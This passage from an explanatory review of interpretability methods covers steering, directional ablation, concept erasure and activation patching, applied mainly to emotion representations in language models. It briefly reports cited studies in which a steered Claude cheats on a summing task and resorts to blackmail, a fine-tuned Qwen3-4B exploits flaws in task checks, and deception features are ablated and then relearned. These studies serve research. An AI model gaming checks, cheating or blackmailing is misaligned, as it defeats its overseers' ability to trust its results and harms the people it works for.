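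Steering only while the model described the photographs reproduced 94.4% of the effect. The fear direction therefore acted mostly by changing how the model described the damage, so the change in c needn't mean that the model applied a new standard to the same evidence.

Adding a random direction or a happiness direction had no significant effect, so the result doesn't come from adding just any direction or any emotion. But Zhou couldn't find a usable steering strength for sadness, the only other negative emotion in the study. The photographs also didn't separate fear from sadness as planned, because the fear scenes were supposed to be more arousing but people had rated the sad scenes as slightly more so. A direction for general unpleasantness might have changed the judgements just as much, so the experiment can't show that the effect is specific to fear.

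### Sounding generous and being generous

The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the choice of control. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured traits such as altruism in Qwen2.5-7B in three ways: another model's rating of the trait in each response, the projection on the trait's vector, and Qwen's choice in an economic game.

In unsteered runs, the ratings and projections mostly agreed. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both. But prompts that encouraged selfishness gave results similar to using no prompt, so the vector may not run from altruism to selfishness.

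The model's choices are a better measure of steering than the projection onto x, because adding βx to an activation raises its dot product with x by β‖x‖², whatever x represents. Similarly, removing the neurons that write a direction must lower the projection on it. In the Dictator Game, the model decides how much of $100 to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. Steering away from altruism had weaker effects, and beyond β = −2 it increased the model's offers. At extreme values in either direction, the text became less coherent, and the stated reasons sometimes didn't match the decision.

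Ratings can greatly overstate a change in behaviour. In a game where the model had cost the other player $100 and could offer compensation, the altruism rating tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the amount offered rose by only half. With a forgiveness vector, ratings and choices moved in opposite directions in several games. In a game about trusting a player who had already betrayed it, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence with a small, careful payment of around $30. The judge model rated these replies as more forgiving, although the steered model sent less money.

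Claude showed the reverse mismatch in the list-summing task. Steering towards "desperate" made it cheat every time, but Sofroniew and colleagues' example transcript contains no visible sign of desperation. A judge that rated only the text's emotional tone would have missed the effect.

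## What does removing the direction show?

Steering shows that adding a direction can produce a behaviour. To find out whether the behaviour depends on the direction when nobody adds it, researchers remove the direction and see what changes. Directional ablation subtracts an activation's entire component along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

This is the same subtraction that removed neutral components from the emotion vectors, but here researchers apply it to activations while the model runs. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) points out that removing −v gives the same result as removing v, so researchers can't pick whichever sign gives the larger effect.

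To remove several directions together, researchers first find perpendicular unit vectors that span them. With these as the columns of a matrix Q, the formula becomes

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here Qᵀh lists the projections on the columns, and multiplying by Q turns that list back into the vector to subtract.

### Zero or average?

A projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose desperate texts have a projection of 12 on some direction and calm texts 8. Setting the projection to zero erases the difference, but it also moves every text far outside the range from 8 to 12. Any change in behaviour could come from that move. The alternative is to set the projection to its average, m:

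h′ = h − (v · h − m)v

With m = 10, this also erases the difference, but it moves each text by only 2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places both replacements on a single dose scale, with a window for values that the model ordinarily produces. Here, the average is in the middle of such a window and zero is well outside it. But the average depends on the reference texts. An average over calm texts alone would be 8, which would make desperate texts look calm instead of putting both groups halfway between calm and desperate.

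### One layer, every layer or the weights?

If researchers remove a direction at only one layer, later layers can add it back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 of a model and removed it at all 80 layers. The number of responses showing the behaviour the paper calls derailing fell from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction had little effect on the behaviour, leaving 19 and 23 derailing responses, even though it changed the wording of 42 and 44 responses.

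Researchers can also edit the weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they compute

W′ = W − vvᵀW

The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so if no component can write along v, the stream's projection on v is zero at every layer. Any constant terms that the components add need the same edit. Editing the weights removes the direction for every token of every conversation, whereas an intervention on activations can target chosen tokens or layers.

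### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Removing one direction may leave the state readable from others. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed removing all the information about a property that a linear probe can read, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method from *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a linear probe, projects the probe's weight directions out of the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing the most common class.

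INLP often removes too much, because a probe's weights are not the direction in which the state changes the activations. In the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues, x1 = s + n and x2 = n, where s is the state and n is noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best probe is x1 − x2. Projecting out its weights leaves both coordinates equal to n + s/2, so a second probe can still partly read the state. Projecting out the second probe's weights then sets both coordinates to zero.

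*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, presents a more precise method. Its central theorem is that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. (This holds for the standard, convex measures of a classifier's error.) Among all the linear edits, with a constant shift allowed, that make the averages equal, LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least. For two conditions with a difference in means δ, overall average μ and covariance matrix Σ, its formula reduces to

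h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction uses the same weights as the best linear probe (the filter, in Haufe and colleagues' terms) to estimate how much of the state an activation contains. The formula then subtracts that amount along the difference in means (the pattern).

| Method | What remains of (s + n, n) | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | 0.5 |
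| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 9 |
| Removing the difference in means | (0, n) | 5 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 |

Only the methods in the last three rows remove all the linear information about s. LEACE does this without changing the noise, which may contain information the model depends on.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Activations could still vary more in one condition than in the other, and a later MLP could detect that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that equal averages don't even guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If three desperate texts score −1, −1 and 2 and all the calm texts score 0, the averages are equal but the AUROC is 0.33.

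Elazar and colleagues applied amnesic probing to grammatical properties in BERT, whose activations have 768 coordinates. The table shows three of the six properties they tested. Each control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
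| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP removed nearly the whole space, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

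As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels and retrained its output step, which should restore performance if the removal took away only the property. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the approach for three properties. For two of them, random removal hurt the model more than INLP did, but it never hurt the model more than LEACE or removing the differences in means.

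An imprecise method can also make a model seem to rely on a property more than it does. The LEACE paper removed part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, fitting the layers in order because each removal changes the activations that later layers receive. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, which would have overstated the effect by a factor of about two and a half.

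### Why removal can change nothing

Suppose a model writes distressed text if either of two coordinates, x1 or x2, exceeds 0.5. Both equal 1 on distressing prompts and 0 on calm ones.

| Prompt | Intervention | x1 | x2 | Distressed text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressing | None | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Distressing | Remove x1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Distressing | Remove x2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Distressing | Remove both | 0 | 0 | No |
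| Calm | None | 0 | 0 | No |
| Calm | Add 1 to x1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Calm | Add 1 to x2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Removing either coordinate alone has no effect, although the model uses both, so a null result doesn't prove that a direction is unused. Steering and ablation can also give different results without either being wrong, because adding one coordinate causes the behaviour even though removing one doesn't stop it.

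It also matters here whether the coordinates are set to zero or to their averages. If 60% of the reference texts are distressing, each coordinate averages 0.6, and setting both to 0.6 makes the model write distressed text on every prompt, including calm ones.

Removing the difference in means would work in this example because that direction is proportional to (1, 1) and so contains both signals. It would fail if the second signal were at a token the researchers did not edit, or if a later layer computed that signal from other information. It could also fail if the researchers had removed the second signal from the direction when they removed the principal components of neutral text.

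Later parts of a model can also compensate for what was removed, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might be expected to teach such compensation.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Models rescale the residual stream before reading it, so removing one part enlarges the rest. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first coordinate and then rescaling gives (0, 1), so the second coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1 even though nothing was added to it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimated that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a removed attention head's direct effect on average, though the amount varied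 greatly. Rescaling can't explain all of the compensation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found in a vision model that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

These mechanisms make null results hard to interpret. For example, *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found directions for empathy in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model and removed each at every layer and token. Except for one direction in Gemma, this had no large effect on how empathetic the replies were, compared with removing five random directions. The models might not use the other directions, or they might have backups. With a sample of only 15, the comparison could also have missed a moderate effect.

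### Equal rank is not equal perturbation

The usual control for ablation, removing the same number of random directions, matches the rank of the removed subspace but rarely changes the activations by the same amount. In a *d*-dimensional activation space, the squared cosine between an activation and a random direction averages 1/*d*, so removing *k* random directions removes about *k*/*d* of the activation's squared length. Removing *k* directions derived from the activations usually removes a much larger share, because activations don't spread evenly over the space.

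*Nine Emotion Centroids* is open to this objection. Removing its pleasant-to-unpleasant axis at every layer made three language models worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, while removing random directions lowered performance by at most 0.88 percentage points. The paper describes the random directions as having equal norm, but this doesn't equalise the disturbance, because ablation removes the activation's component along a direction, which doesn't depend on the direction's length.

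In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) measured and corrected for the difference. They studied Qwen2.5-Instruct at 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. From 7,417 labelled Reddit comments, they derived directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Each direction is the average activation for one emotion minus the average of the other seven. The eight directions sum to zero, so they span only seven dimensions. The researchers removed this subspace from one layer at the tokens of a tweet or film review, then compared the model's probabilities of answering "positive" and "negative".

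Removing the whole emotion subspace lowered accuracy on tweets from 87.2% to 77.8% in the small model and from 87.5% to 77.8% in the larger one. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. But the emotion subspace contained 4.66% and 8.10% of the activations' squared length, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for the random subspaces. Removing it therefore disturbed the activations 6 times as much in the small model and 23 times as much in the larger one.

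To equalise the disturbances, Khan and colleagues removed only a fraction β of the emotion component:

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

The squared length of this change is proportional to β², so matching the size of the average random removal requires a β of about √(0.77/4.66) = 0.41 in the small model and √(0.35/8.10) = 0.21 in the larger one. The researchers chose β separately for each text and repeated the comparison with 50 random subspaces. The last column of the table gives the extra accuracy lost compared with random removal of the same size, with 95% confidence intervals.

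| Texts | Model | Points lost, full removal | Extra points lost, matched removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.5B | 9.33 | 2.39 (1.21 to 3.67) |
| Tweets | 3B | 9.67 | 1.10 (0.22 to 2.05) |
| Film reviews | 0.5B | 1.50 | 0.66 (−0.10 to 1.49) |
| Film reviews | 3B | 4.17 | 0.57 (0.12 to 1.09) |

Each test used 600 texts, so the extra losses on tweets amount to about 14 texts in the small model and 7 in the larger one. Khan and colleagues repeated all four comparisons after cleaning the directions with neutral text, making eight in total. After a correction for the number of comparisons, all four tweet results remained statistically significant and none of the film-review results did. When the researchers instead widened the confidence intervals to allow for eight comparisons, only the small model's tweet results stayed clearly above zero. They had looked at the tweets earlier in the work,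 and they treat all these results as exploratory.

The matched test is fairer, and it shows that a small disturbance within the emotion subspace does more harm on tweets than an equally small one elsewhere. But it leaves most of the emotion component in place, so it can't show how much the models depend on the whole component. Full removal takes out the whole component, but its large effect might come partly from the size of the change.

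Even the matched result may not be specific to emotion. The subspace contained 59% and 57% of the squared length of a direction that separates positive from negative tweets, compared with about 1% or less for random subspaces. Removing the emotion subspace therefore also removed much of the sentiment that the models had to report. A better control would be another subspace derived from real text that contains as much of the activations as the emotion subspace does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its random control isn't matched this way, and so can't separate the effect of removing a particular subspace from the effect of removing any subspace the model uses heavily.

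### Removing the pain direction

Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain direction from all 25 models and gave them 100 conversations from the categories that had activated that direction most. In these conversations, the user gaslights, insults or repeatedly rejects the model, denies that it is a person, or accuses it of moral failure. For comparison, the researchers also removed fear, negative-emotion and random directions.

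Editing the weights reduced the projection on the pain direction to zero at every layer, and removing a subspace built from the pain directions of several layers reduced it to close to zero. Removing a different pain direction at each layer reduced it by only about 40%. Tagliabue and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the directions they removed and the direction they measured. If an activation lies entirely along the measured direction, removing another direction reduces the projection by a fraction equal to the squared cosine between the two, so a cosine of 0.63 would produce a 40% drop. Researchers who don't check the projection after an ablation could mistake incomplete removal for evidence that the direction is unimportant.

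In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before, whichever method the researchers used. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. When told that it thought and felt nothing, it replied, "That's a good one! I'm glad you're enjoying the humor." It did this in none of the 100 conversations before the ablation, and in none after the researchers removed the fear, negative-emotion or random directions. It did so in 6 conversations after they removed the template version of the pain direction, 17 after they removed the free-sentence version and 26 after they removed both. The pain direction seems to affect whether this model, at least, treats hostility as hostility or as a joke.

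The null result in the other models is weak evidence, as Tagliabue and colleagues accept. Before the ablation, these models mostly agreed with the user or stated that an AI has no feelings, so removing the pain direction could hardly reduce the distress they expressed.

A stronger test would start from a behaviour the model already shows, such as Claude's blackmail in the case of desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues stopped the blackmail by steering away from "desperate", but steering differs from removing the direction because subtracting a fixed amount can push the projection well below its ordinary range.

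### Removing emotions from a vision-language model

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a task the model could already do. Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images and text, identified the emotion in nearly every face in their two test sets. The researchers derived vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from other photographs of faces. They subtracted the average of the six vectors from each one. The resulting vectors span a five-dimensional subspace, which the researchers removed at one layer from the tokens that represent the image.

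| Removed | Accuracy, RAF-DB faces | Accuracy, AffectNet faces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| One emotion direction (average of six) | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| Half of the emotion component | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| The whole emotion component | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| Five random dimensions | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Removing the whole subspace reduced accuracy much more than removing a single direction did on average, so testing only single directions would have understated how much the model relies on these directions. However, the random subspaces matched the emotion subspace only in rank and probably changed the activations less, so part of the gap between them may come from the size of the change, as with the tweets.

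The model still recognised most of the faces, far more than the 14% expected from guessing among the seven options (the six emotions and neutral). Xing and colleagues conclude that the directions contribute to recognition but don't capture all the information it uses. The rest could lie in other dimensions at the same layer. Attention could also have moved some of it from the image to later tokens before the layer where they intervened.

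### Can a removed concept come back?

An ablation that works may not last if the model receives more training. Kapelko (2025) tested this in *Cyclic Ablation* on DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million parameters. Kapelko targeted deception, defined as giving a false answer when the prompt calls for one. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko removed up to 50 sparse autoencoder features that were more active on deceptive than on truthful statements, then trained the model on deceptive statements for five passes through the data.

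A "deception score" fell sharply after each removal and recovered during training, often rising above its earlier level. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko interprets this as evidence that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general abilities.

The experiment shows that removal didn't prevent relearning, but it doesn't show that the original model had a backup. Training on deceptive statements would probably teach the behaviour even to a model that had never had it. The score is also a poor measure of deception, because it compares feature activations on deceptive and truthful statements and doesn't check whether the model's answers are false. Training on such a narrow set of texts could have raised the perplexity without any ablation, and most of the rise occurred during training.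 Kapelko acknowledges that the study lacks a control that removes random features. Giving an intact copy the same training would show how much of the damage comes from the removals.

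## What does swapping activations between two runs show?

Activation patching replaces part of an activation with a value the model computed on another prompt, whereas ablation replaces it with zero or an average. Researchers choose two prompts that differ only in the psychological state, copy one component's activation from the run on one prompt (the source run) into the run on the other (the base run), and let the model compute everything after it as usual. If the output shifts towards that of the source run, the component passed on information that distinguishes the two prompts.

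### The share of the difference restored

Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge*, used pairs such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and "I received a rotten cake. I feel". The prompts in a pair have the same grammar and number of tokens. For one attention head at a time, the researchers took the head's output at the last token of one prompt, inserted it into the run on the other, and calculated

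m = (L_patched − L_base) / (L_source − L_base)

Here L is the model's score for the emotion word it favours on the source prompt, minus its score for the word it favours on the base prompt. Suppose the source prompt describes a delicious cake and the base prompt a rotten one, so L is the score for "happy" minus the score for "disgusted". If L is 3 on the source prompt and −2 on the base prompt, and inserting a head's output from the source run into the base run raises L from −2 to −1.5, then m = 0.5/5 = 0.1, meaning the head restores a tenth of the difference.

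The researchers tested 100 pairs for each of six emotions and kept heads with m above 0.05. From these they chose the 4 to 20 heads per model that attended most to content words in ordinary dialogues. They then increased the chosen heads' attention to the content words those heads already attended to most. In Gemma3-4B, this raised accuracy at recognising emotions in conversations from 50.3% to 59.6%, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers lowered it to 41.9% on average. The chosen heads therefore matter for recognising emotion, although part of the gain may come from having selected heads that attend to content words.

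The pairs leave a confound, because a head that carried only the word "delicious" could restore the prediction as well as one that carried happiness. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models learn rules from examples, also takes activations from a source prompt with the same rule but different tokens, so any effect that remains can't depend on particular words. A similar control for the cake prompts could use a happy text about a different subject as the source.

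### Restoring a state and disrupting it

Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the calm run into the desperate one, and measure how much of the difference disappears. The two tests can give different results for the same component, because one changes it within the calm run and the other within the desperate run.

Suppose a head contributes a signal h and the rest of the model contributes a signal r. Both are 0 in the calm run and 1 in the desperate run. The table shows three ways they could determine the score for a desperate reply.

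| How the signals combine | Score | Total difference | Restored by patching h into the calm run | Lost by patching h into the desperate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 3h + 2r | 5 | 3 (60%) | 3 (60%) |
| They reinforce each other | 3h + 2r + 4hr | 9 | 3 (33%) | 7 (78%) |
| Either is enough | 3h + 3r − 3hr | 3 | 3 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

When the signals reinforce each other, restoring h alone understates how much the desperate reply depends on h. When either signal alone is enough, as in the earlier redundancy example, restoring h reproduces the whole difference, but disrupting h changes nothing.

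In causal mediation analysis, the total effect is the change in the score when the whole prompt changes. The indirect effect through h is the change when only h takes its value from the source run, which is what restoring measures. The direct effect is the change when the prompt changes but h keeps its base value. If the signals add together, the total of 5 is an indirect effect of 3 plus a direct effect of 2. If they reinforce each other, the indirect and direct effects are still 3 and 2, but the total is 9, because the other 4 appears only when both signals change. A restored share of 33% therefore doesn't mean that other components account for the remaining 67%.

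If two prompts line up token by token, copying the residual stream at every token of one layer restores exactly the total effect, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?*. This is because everything after that layer depends only on the copied values. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) patched tone of voice and emotion in models that process speech, and found that swapping all positions sometimes moved the answer the wrong way. With aligned recordings, that swap should reproduce the source run, so either the recordings didn't line up or the source run itself gave the unexpected answer.

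Patching activations at only some of the tokens can restore more than 100% of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz used film reviews whose positive and negative versions differ in an adjective and a verb. In Pythia-410m, patching both words restored 120% of the total effect at layer 14 and 122% at layer 15. The resulting mix of activations evidently pushed the answer further than the real review did.

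### Estimating the effect from gradients

Each patch needs its own run of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each head at a single token takes 1,024 runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates how quickly the output score M would change with each activation. The true effect of replacing a_base with a_source, and its estimate, are

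Δ = M(a_source) − M(a_base)

Δ̂ = ∇M · (a_source − a_base)

where ∇M is the gradient at a_base. The estimate is exact if M changes at a constant rate between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as Δ − Δ̂ and proposes a second-order correction, which also takes into account how the gradient changes.

The estimate fails badly when a component's effect levels off. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the score is 1 − e^(−5a), which rises by 0.993 as a goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is only 0.034 at a = 1, which makes the component look almost irrelevant, and 5 at a = 0, which overstates the effect fivefold. Averaging the gradient along the path between the two values fixes this. Even five points (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) give an average of 0.953.

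Attention weights can level off in the same way. If a head already gives one token 99% of its attention, a small change to its query barely alters the weights, but a large one could shift its attention to other tokens. Gradient estimates have fewer sources of error close to the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz estimated the effect of swapping the last token's final activation, using gradients taken halfway between the original activation and its replacement. The median error was between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model.

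Researchers can therefore use attribution patching to make a shortlist and then patch the components on it. They should also patch a random sample of components with low estimates, because attribution patching can underestimate a component's effect and leave it off the shortlist.

### Transferring an emotion from one text to another

The broadest patching study of emotion is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025), which covers ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. The models read people's descriptions of events and had to name which of 13 emotions the writer had reported feeling. For each model, the researchers kept only the examples it got right, which left at least 2,700. They then copied activations from one example into another with a different emotion and counted how often the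 model's answer changed to the first example's emotion. They patched five layers at a time, and only at the last token, where they expected the emotion signal to be strongest.

In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching the residual stream had no effect in the early layers but usually transferred the emotion from about layer 10 onward. Success in the last layers is inevitable because the last token's final activation determines the answer to any question, so the results for separate components are more informative. Patching attention outputs worked only around layers 9 to 11, and patching MLP outputs worked slightly later. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers brings emotional information from the text to the last token, where the MLPs process it. The other models also showed a peak in the middle layers, though the transfer worked less well in larger ones. On a different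 task with similar syntax, the final layers mattered most.

These patches show where the model forms its answer, but they may transfer the chosen answer instead of a representation of the emotion. Numbering the emotions differently in the two prompts and asking for a number would help distinguish these possibilities. If sadness is number 3 in the source prompt and number 5 in the other, a patch that transfers the emotion should produce "5", and one that transfers the answer should produce "3".

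Many of Tak and colleagues' texts also name the emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) compared such texts with vignettes that convey emotion only through the situation, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn nearby. The results table gives the success rate of residual-stream patching at the best layer, with the layer in brackets. Guessing among the eight emotions would succeed 12.5% of the time.

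| Model | Between texts with emotion words | Between vignettes | From texts into vignettes, same emotion | From texts into vignettes, different emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 75.0% (11) | 44.6% (12) | 87.5% (11) | 100% (9) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5% (26) | 50.0% (19) | 87.5% (26) | 100% (26) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.5% (38) | 62.5% (26) | 87.5% (26) | 100% (26) |

The best layer depends heavily on the type of text. In Gemma, it moves from layer 38 to layer 26 when the text has no emotion words. Some of this shift could be noise because the samples were small, with only 8 and 17 pairs in the last two columns. Choosing the best layer also biases every figure upward.

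Keeman was surprised that patches from a different emotion succeeded more often, and concludes that they transfer a general signal that the text is emotional, after which the model identifies the specific emotion from the vignette it is processing. This would follow if success meant naming the vignette's own emotion. But the paper describes success as a shift towards the source's emotion. By that definition, a rate of 100% would mean that the patch transfers the emotion itself. Reporting which emotion the model named after each patch would show which interpretation is right.

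Keeman also set the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time to zero and called a layer critical if accuracy fell by more than 20%. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 12 of the 16 attention layers were critical for the vignettes. In Gemma-2-9B, no attention layers and only two MLP layers were critical, although patching a single layer often transferred the emotion. Keeman takes this as a sign that larger models process emotion in a more distributed way. That may be true, but the two tests would probably give different results anyway, because patching the residual stream copies the accumulated output of all earlier layers, while zeroing removes the output of just one.

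### Results that change with the layer

Studies disagree about which layers matter. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) patched every attention head in a 32-layer model on two emotional tasks. The heads that helped were concentrated in layers 0 to 3, and many in the middle and late layers had a weak opposing effect. This seems to contradict Tak and colleagues, but the early heads may only have passed on information about the words that differed between the prompts.

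Researchers can also patch between two versions of a model. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to exploit flaws in how tasks are checked. They then replaced its residual stream at certain prompt tokens with the original model's, one layer at a time. This reduced the cheating at roughly layers 11 to 19 but not at layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35. The early and late layers may still play a part. The remaining fine-tuned layers can rebuild the behaviour after an early patch, and attention may already have carried the relevant information to later tokens before a late one.

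The size of the effect can be as unstable as its location. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activations between a base Apertus model and its fine-tuned version, which scored 0.43 and −0.04 respectively on one measure. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for a text into the base model transferred 22% to 46% of this difference at layers 2 to 12, and nothing from layer 14 onward. Inserting its activations for the tokens *after* the text lowered the score to −0.48 at layer 12, a drop nearly twice the difference between the two models. The paper concludes that mixing two models' activations in one run produces effects of its own.

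### Patching along a single direction

Replacing a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the prompts. To test a single direction v of length 1, researchers replace only the projection on it:

h′ = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v

This can activate a pathway that is inactive for both prompts. Suppose coordinate c is −1 for calm prompts and 1 for desperate ones, but no later component uses it. The output depends only on coordinate d, which is 0 for both. The table shows the result of patching the calm activation, (c, d) = (−1, 0), from the desperate one, (1, 0).

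| What is patched | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| c alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The projection on (1, 1)/√2 differs between the prompts because of c, and changing the projection affects the output because of d. The patch therefore changes the output by setting d to a value it has on neither prompt.

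Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and report a case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". To do this, it uses information about which name came first. The researchers looked for a direction that carries this information, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

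They also split each direction into a part that affects the output of the next weights and a part that those weights discard. The MLP's output weights map 3,072 neurons to only 768 coordinates, so they discard at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity.

| Location in layer 8 | Whole activation | Learned direction | Readable part alone | Discarded part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% | 0% |
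| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% | 13.9% |

Patching all the MLP neurons slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one learned direction nearly halved that preference. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers patched the direction's two parts separately, as in the toy example. For a direction in the residual stream, patching the readable part alone kept most of the effect, as one would expect if the model really uses that direction.

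Training a direction for its effect makes this problem more likely. In the toy example, the difference in means is (2, 0), which lies along c alone, so patching along it would correctly show no effect.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as a normal result of representations being spread over many neurons. As another example, they trained directions on the attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2. No single head was enough to switch the name order, but leaving head 6 or head 10 out of the full set weakened the effect most.

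They also argue that separating the two parts can lead researchers to reject a good direction. They use a small network from the original paper, which copies its input to hidden units 1 and 3 and outputs twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Everyone agrees that unit 3 carries the input to the output. But the readable part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the effect. With a source input of 5 and a base input of 1, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

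This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues do rescale it to length 1, because they patch along the direction of the readable part, and the output is then 5. However, the readable part of the illusory direction also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The example therefore shows that the test can fail to detect bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

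Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in preference can look large when the initial preference was tiny, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the preference here was initially large. The model favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% reduces this to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a task, so three with effects of this size could reverse the answer.

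Both sides accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree on how to describe the unpatched model. In the toy example, one can say that d is dormant, or that (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both carry the state and cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are equivalent but find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pairs that cancel perfectly. Under either description, the activation as a whole doesn't pass the difference on to the output, so the patch isn't evidence that this component ordinarily produces the behaviour.

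A useful check is therefore to compare the effect of swapping a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place. This doesn't require splitting the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the opposite way, as happens with (1, −1)/√2 in the toy example.

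Patching a direction trained by DAS often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation of a film review's verb at layer 10 moved the model's verdict by 9% of the total effect, while patching a DAS direction moved it by 86%. Across six small models and many tasks, most of them grammatical, DAS directions had the larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the directions to match a measured effect instead.

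They also repeated the verb patch while holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. Nearly all of the excess disappeared, so the learned direction had worked mainly by drawing attention to the verb, which swapping the whole activation didn't do. Holding attention fixed can't detect every inflated effect, though, because the excess remained at the last word, where the model produces its verdict.

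## Why can a readable state fail to affect the answer?

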